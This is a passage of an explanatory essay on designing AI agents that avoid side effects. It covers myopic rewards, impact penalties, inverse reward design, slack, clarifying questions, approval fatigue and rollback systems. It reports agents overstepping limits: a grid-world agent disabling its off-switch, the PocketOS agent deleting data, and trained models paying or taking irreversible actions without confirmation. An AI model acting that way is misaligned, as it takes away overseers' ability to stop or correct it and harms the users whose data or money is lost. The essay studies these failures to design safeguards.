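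$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^5 \hat r_5 + \gamma^6 \hat V$$

where $\hat V$ is an estimate of everything that will follow the sixth step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first six steps would carry only about 6% of the total weight and the estimate could carry the rest. The agent learns this estimate from experience, which is practical for a simulated robot that can repeat its task many times. No agent has operated a reservoir for forty years, so an estimate of the cost of silt would have to come from a simulator or from engineers.

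Replanning also can't take back a step, so it would not help the reservoir agent once a great storm had begun.

### Three horizons

The dispute mixes up three time spans that an engineer can set separately: how far ahead the agent predicts, how late a result can come and still count towards its reward, and how far ahead people look when they evaluate its actions.

| Approach | How far the agent predicts | Results that count towards its reward | How people evaluate it |
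|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with a small $g$ | A few steps | Mainly those few steps | By results over the full period |
| HaM-World | Six steps, plus an estimate of the rest | Those of the whole task | By its total score |
| MONA | No set limit | Those of the current step | By predicting the later value of each action |
| Boxed agent | No set limit | Those before the door opens | By what happens in the room |

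Much of the apparent disagreement comes from mixing up the columns. Jiang's result is a reason to predict less far ahead when the model is poor. Cohen and Farquhar are concerned with the rewards, and neither objects to an agent that can foresee distant events. The silt and the harm from advice that people approve too soon are reasons for the evaluators to look further ahead, which they can do whatever the agent's horizon.

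Short-term and long-term planning are harder to separate in language models. The essay *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* points out that an agent can plan implicitly, by imitating patterns that human planners left in its training text. Rewarding a model only for short-term results removes one source of long-term plans, but the model may have learned others from that text.

At the reservoir, the company could reward the agent for each month's electricity and for a hydrologist's rating of that month's schedule. The hydrologist knows what silt does over forty years and would approve a week of flushing, so the agent would learn to flush without having a forty-year goal. But it would not learn a better method if the hydrologist could not recognise that the method was better. Any slow damage that the hydrologist failed to foresee would also continue, because the rest of the agent's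 reward would cover only one month's electricity.

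## Should an AI limit its impact or ask first?

When engineers write an objective, they can account only for the effects they know about, just as hydrologists can judge a reservoir's release schedule only by its known effects. Some researchers therefore want an agent to change as little as possible beyond its task, regardless of what people value. Others want it to infer or ask what people want before it acts.

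### The case for limiting impact

An impact measure is a penalty on how much an agent changes the world or its own future options. Designers don't have to list everything the agent should leave undamaged, such as vases, fish and photographs, because the penalty covers any large change. The idea is based on Amodei and colleagues' point that large accidental changes usually make things worse.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) adds that designers usually correct an objective after they see it go wrong. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, they can change its goal and lose only a few minutes. If it breaks expensive equipment, changing the goal comes too late to prevent the damage. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue other goals can still serve the corrected one.

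Every impact measure needs a baseline, which is the state of the world that the agent's results are compared with, and a distance $d$ from that baseline. If $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ the baseline and λ the weight of the penalty, the agent maximises

$$r - \lambda\, d(s; s')$$

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a vase and an omelette to explain how large the penalty for side effects should be. A robot saves only a little time by walking through a vase, so a modest penalty should make it go around. But a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so the penalty must be small enough to allow that.

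One simple distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This treats all irreversible damage alike, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts how many states have become harder to reach:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

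Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $R(s;x)$ is the reachability of state $x$ from state $s$. It is 1 if the agent is already in $x$, decreases as the number of steps needed to reach $x$ grows, and is 0 if the agent cannot reach $x$.

Suppose the number of steps doesn't matter and only three vases can change. Each is whole or broken, so there are eight states, all reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts four of the eight states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. The penalty grows with each broken vase, but by less each time.

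### A vase in the way of a robot

Turner and his co-authors measure options by goals instead of states, a method they call attainable utility preservation. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the agent's reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$R$ is the ordinary reward and $N$ is the number of other goals. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could earn on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that goal. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the average change, compared with doing nothing, in how well the agent could pursue the other goals.

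For example, a robot might earn 1 for crossing a room and lose 0.01 for every step. The straight path takes four steps, one of which breaks a vase, and the way round takes six. The other goals are to put flowers in the vase, to carry the vase to the kitchen, and to wait by the door. The robot could earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on these goals if it does nothing, and 0, 0 and 0.71 if it breaks the vase, so the average change is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.01)/3 = 0.57. If an ordinary step changes the robot's prospects by 0.01 on average, the straight path is worth 0.96 − 0.60λ and the way round 0.94 − 0.06λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty for these changes.

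| Weight λ | Straight through the vase | Way round | Standing still | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.934 | 0 | Goes round |
| 20 | −11.04 | −0.26 | 0 | Doesn't move |

In this room, any weight between about 0.04 and 15 works. The example is easy because two of the three goals involve the vase. But Turner and his co-authors generated the other goals at random in small grid worlds, and five were enough to prevent a side effect. They suggest this works because goals overlap. Spilt paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

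The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off could preserve all its options by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In the 2019 paper, a planning agent with the full penalty passed all five grid worlds, each of which tested for a different mistake. An agent with relative reachability failed two, disabling its off-switch in one and putting a rescued vase back in danger in the other. Turner and his co-authors expect that relative reachability would pass too if it used their baseline and penalised gains.

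### From a video game to language models

The largest early test, in 2020, used SafeLife, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. Changes to the green patterns on the grid don't affect its reward, but they count as side effects. The test used only one extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and compared the agent with one trained on the task alone.

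| Task | Side effects, compared with the ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty on any change to the grid protected the green patterns better in two of the tasks where no cells appeared at random. In tasks where cells did appear at random, the agent with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward. The results are encouraging for 2020, but the agents faced the same levels in testing as in training, and a strong enough penalty made the agent stop moving, as in the vase example.

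Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the formula to language-model agents. They replaced the extra goals with overseers, such as smaller language models, that score each proposed action. The penalty is the difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The method also adjusts the weight after every action:

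$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm that people will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so the agent needs 19 harmless actions to return to its earlier level of caution. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the rates of harm came close to the chosen targets. But the method can learn only from harm that somebody observes soon after the action, so it would not help with silt. It also reaches its target by letting some harm happen, which is unacceptable if a single mistake can destroy a company's database.

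### Where impact measures go wrong

The choice of baseline causes several problems. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

Measuring impact against a world where the agent never acted solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But it can lead the agent to undo its good work. Suppose its task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that will carry it to destruction. Without the agent the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent collects its reward for the rescue, then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation.

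Turner's formula avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing for one step, so the agent is penalized for each change only once. To count delayed damage, the agent must also predict what would happen afterwards. The formula also removes the incentive to undo changes, whether undoing them would be useful or harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it.

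Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. At the reservoir, silt builds up when the agent does nothing, so an impact measure that compares actions with doing nothing wouldn't penalize the agent for never flushing it out. But it would penalize flushing, which changes how much water the agent can store later, so it would make the silt problem slightly worse.

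The size of a change is also a poor guide to how harmful it is. In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ can't fix this, because a higher weight only brings the plant closer to shutting down.

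Some harms hardly affect the agent's options. Turner and colleagues note that their formula penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. A car that splashes a pedestrian can still drive anywhere it could before, and the reservoir agent can set its gates just as freely after the fish eggs have died. The penalty would cover the fish only if one of the other goals involved them, which would require someone to have thought of the fish beforehand.

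Finally, the agent predicts its impact with its own world model. The PocketOS agent apparently thought it was deleting test data, so it would have predicted a small impact. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a large penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback, so that the impact measure helps decide when to ask.

### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent can also learn about what people want by treating its stated objective as evidence about the true one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach. It assumes that a designer chooses an objective that works well in the environments used for testing, so the objective is weak evidence about situations that never came up there.

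In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. Her test area has no lava, so she doesn't mention it in the objective. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the objective literally, it may drive straight in.

Let $\tilde w$ be the objective Alice wrote, $w$ a candidate for the true one, and $V_w(\tilde w)$ the true value, if $w$ is right, of what the robot does in the test area when it follows $\tilde w$. The probability that Alice would write $\tilde w$ is then

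$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w)}$$

where β is higher for a better designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely candidate reward functions, in which crossing a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or +10. All three imply the same behaviour in a test area without lava, so they remain equally likely. Driving around the lava lowers the reward by 4. A robot that plans for the average drives through, because the average reward for crossing is 0. The researchers' robot plans for the worst candidate, so it drives around the lava to lose 4 rather than 10.

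In simulated tests, robots using this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the objective literally. Even without a lava detector, robots using the method could avoid lava by recognising that its raw sensor readings were unlike those in the test area. All the robots did worse when another program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The program was likely to label some lava as target, which misled the robots that took the objective literally. The labels also made it harder for the other robots to infer which objectives fitted the behaviour in the test area and how uncertain to be about them.

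At the reservoir, this method could protect the fish if the company had tested its objective on a simulated river that never ran dry. The agent would then avoid drying out the river, as Alice's robot avoids lava. But if the river had run dry in the tests and the company had kept the same objective, the agent would take that as evidence that a dry river was acceptable.

A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be a better use of the robot's uncertainty. Their method also takes a lot of computation in larger environments, and it requires the true objective, or something close to it, to be among the candidates.

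### Giving up a little performance

Often an agent could avoid a side effect by doing its task slightly less well. In a method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the user decides in advance how much performance to give up, an amount they call the slack. If $V(\pi)$ is the task value of policy π, $V^*$ the best possible task value, $N(\pi)$ the expected penalty for side effects and δ the slack, the agent solves

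$$\min_\pi N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \ge V^* - \delta$$

The agent starts without knowing which effects people dislike and learns the penalty from their feedback.

Suppose a self-driving car's fastest trip takes 20 minutes and passes five puddles with people beside them, and slowing down for each puddle adds 30 seconds. With two minutes of slack, the car can slow down for four puddles. It chooses the four where the feedback indicates that splashing would be worst, and splashes the people at the fifth. With another 30 seconds of slack, it would splash nobody.

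The user of an impact measure has to choose λ, which means deciding how many seconds of delay it is worth to avoid a splash. A slack of two minutes is easier to understand, and it guarantees a delay of no more than two minutes, provided the car's estimates of travel time are right. But once the slack is used up, the task takes priority over avoiding side effects, so the car could injure a pedestrian to arrive on time. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

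In a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the agent begins by assuming that it may not change anything whose importance is uncertain. If it can do its task under that restriction, it goes ahead without asking. If it can't, it asks which of those things it may change, choosing the questions whose answers will be most useful. In a later version, the agent stops if the side effects are unavoidable.

### Do present agents ask?

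Language-model agents can ask questions in plain words, but they often guess instead, as SABENCH found with ambiguous office requests. When Ji and colleagues gave agents vague instructions about live systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question in 38.3% of runs in the software OpenCode and 44.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%.

How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after writing a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it. If they are right, developers could get a model to ask more often without retraining it.

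Agents asked more often as an instruction's target became less clear, because a question like "which branch do you mean?" is easy to formulate. They were less consistent when the intended action was unclear. In Claude Code, Haiku's rate of asking rose from 30.2% to 63.1% as the action became less clear, then fell to 49.6% for the least clear instructions. Higher stakes raised the rate only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

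An agent that asks only when it is unsure will not ask before making a mistake it is confident about. A stricter rule is to ask before any action with lasting effects, however sure the agent is, but then the agent has to know which of its tools have such effects. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to teach this to small open models. They built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels: it only computes, it reads data, it makes a correctable change, or it does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it.

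Before training, the model Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on examples of good behaviour, it took none on the same kind of task. The training transferred poorly to an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. The untrained model skipped confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks there, but two trained versions skipped it 24 and 37 times. When told to buy something, the trained models paid without confirmation in about half of the tasks or more.

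The researchers suspected that the models had learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names. They trained another version with the tools' effects written into their descriptions and many of the tools renamed, but it still skipped confirmation 19 times. No version learned to ask which of two contacts with the same name the user meant. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so stronger agents may not share this failure to generalise. Still, the results suggest that the software should enforce confirmation itself when a tool's effects are known, instead of relying on the model to ask.

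### Do people read the requests?

A request for approval prevents harm only if someone reads it. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue and has introduced a mode that asks less often.

A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Suppose that 93 of every 100 requests are harmless. A user who reads every request and rejects only the seven harmful ones approves 93%. So does a user who approves 93% at random without reading them, but that user lets through six or seven of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, a company would have to insert some requests that people should refuse, count how many are approved, and not carry them out. The case of the doctors who reviewed the health programme's scores gives reason to doubt that people would catch the harmful requests.

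The wording of a request also matters. If the reservoir agent only asked to release water through the turbines, an engineer would have no reason to object. If it also wrote that the river would rise by 2.5 metres and that the limit was 6 metres, an engineer who knew the bridge could catch the mistake.

Asking less often should also help people pay attention to each request. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and only 20 are irreversible, its user could read 20 requests carefully, but probably not 1,000. The agent can take the other 980 actions without asking, as long as someone can reverse any that turn out badly.

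### Making actions reversible

Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that let agents undo their work. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for every step in advance and, if the task fails, runs these actions in reverse order. For example, an agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. STRATUS divides the work into limited stages, saves the state before each one, and reverses any stage that made matters worse according to a severity measure.

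*AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent and its environment to an earlier point but keeps a record of what went wrong, so the next attempt can be different. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool to request such a return, but the agent must give a concrete reason. The tool helps only if the agent realises it has made a mistake, and the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied often didn't. A person or an automatic test may have to trigger the return instead.

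*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but the agent's changes to the outside world may be only partly reversible. Cancelling a hotel booking may incur a fee, and a second email doesn't make the recipient forget the first. PocketOS's data was likewise recovered too late to help that Saturday's customers.

Restoring only an agent's memory to an earlier state can cause new harm, because an agent that has forgotten a payment may pay again. Kovalenko and Redchych cite an experiment in which leading agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Giving each action a unique key, so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat, reduced one rate of repeated actions from 28% to 4%.

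Somebody has to determine which actions are reversible before an agent acts. *POLAR* criticises systems that reveal how to undo an action only after carrying it out, and proposes working out the recovery path first. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) refers to a public registry that classifies agents' actions by reversibility. Such a registry can be wrong or out of date, but people can inspect it before an accident, which they can't do with a guess an agent makes as it acts.

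### Which errors each method can catch

The table assumes that each method works as intended and that nothing else protects against the error.

| Method | World model | Objective | Horizon | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measure | No: it uses the same model | Yes, if the harm closes off options | Only for late harm that the agent predicts and its actions cause | Rarely: the mistake also distorts the predicted impact |
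| Inverse reward design | No | Yes, in situations absent from the tests | No | No |
| Slack | No | Yes, after people report the harm | Only if the feedback covers late harm | No |
| Clarifying question | If the agent is in doubt and the person knows the answer | Yes, if the agent recognises the gap | If the person looks further ahead | Only if the question reveals the mistake |
| Approval of irreversible actions | If the reader knows better | If the reader sees the harm coming | Rarely | If the request shows the mistaken premise |
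| Reversible execution | If someone notices in time | If someone notices in time | No: the harm appears too late | If someone notices in time |

Impact measures and inverse reward design mainly address errors in the objective, and the best evidence for both comes from small artificial worlds. Asking a person first and undoing mistakes can deal with more kinds of error because they bring in information that the agent lacked when it made its plan. They are therefore the better choice for today's software agents, which should need approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Less can be undone at the reservoir, because water can't be recovered once it has gone through the turbines, so an engineer would have to check large releases beforehand.

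None of these methods deals well with the silt. It builds up because the agent never flushes the reservoir, so there is no action to penalise, approve or reverse. The agent could ask whether to flush it, but its plan covers only one season, so it has no reason to ask.
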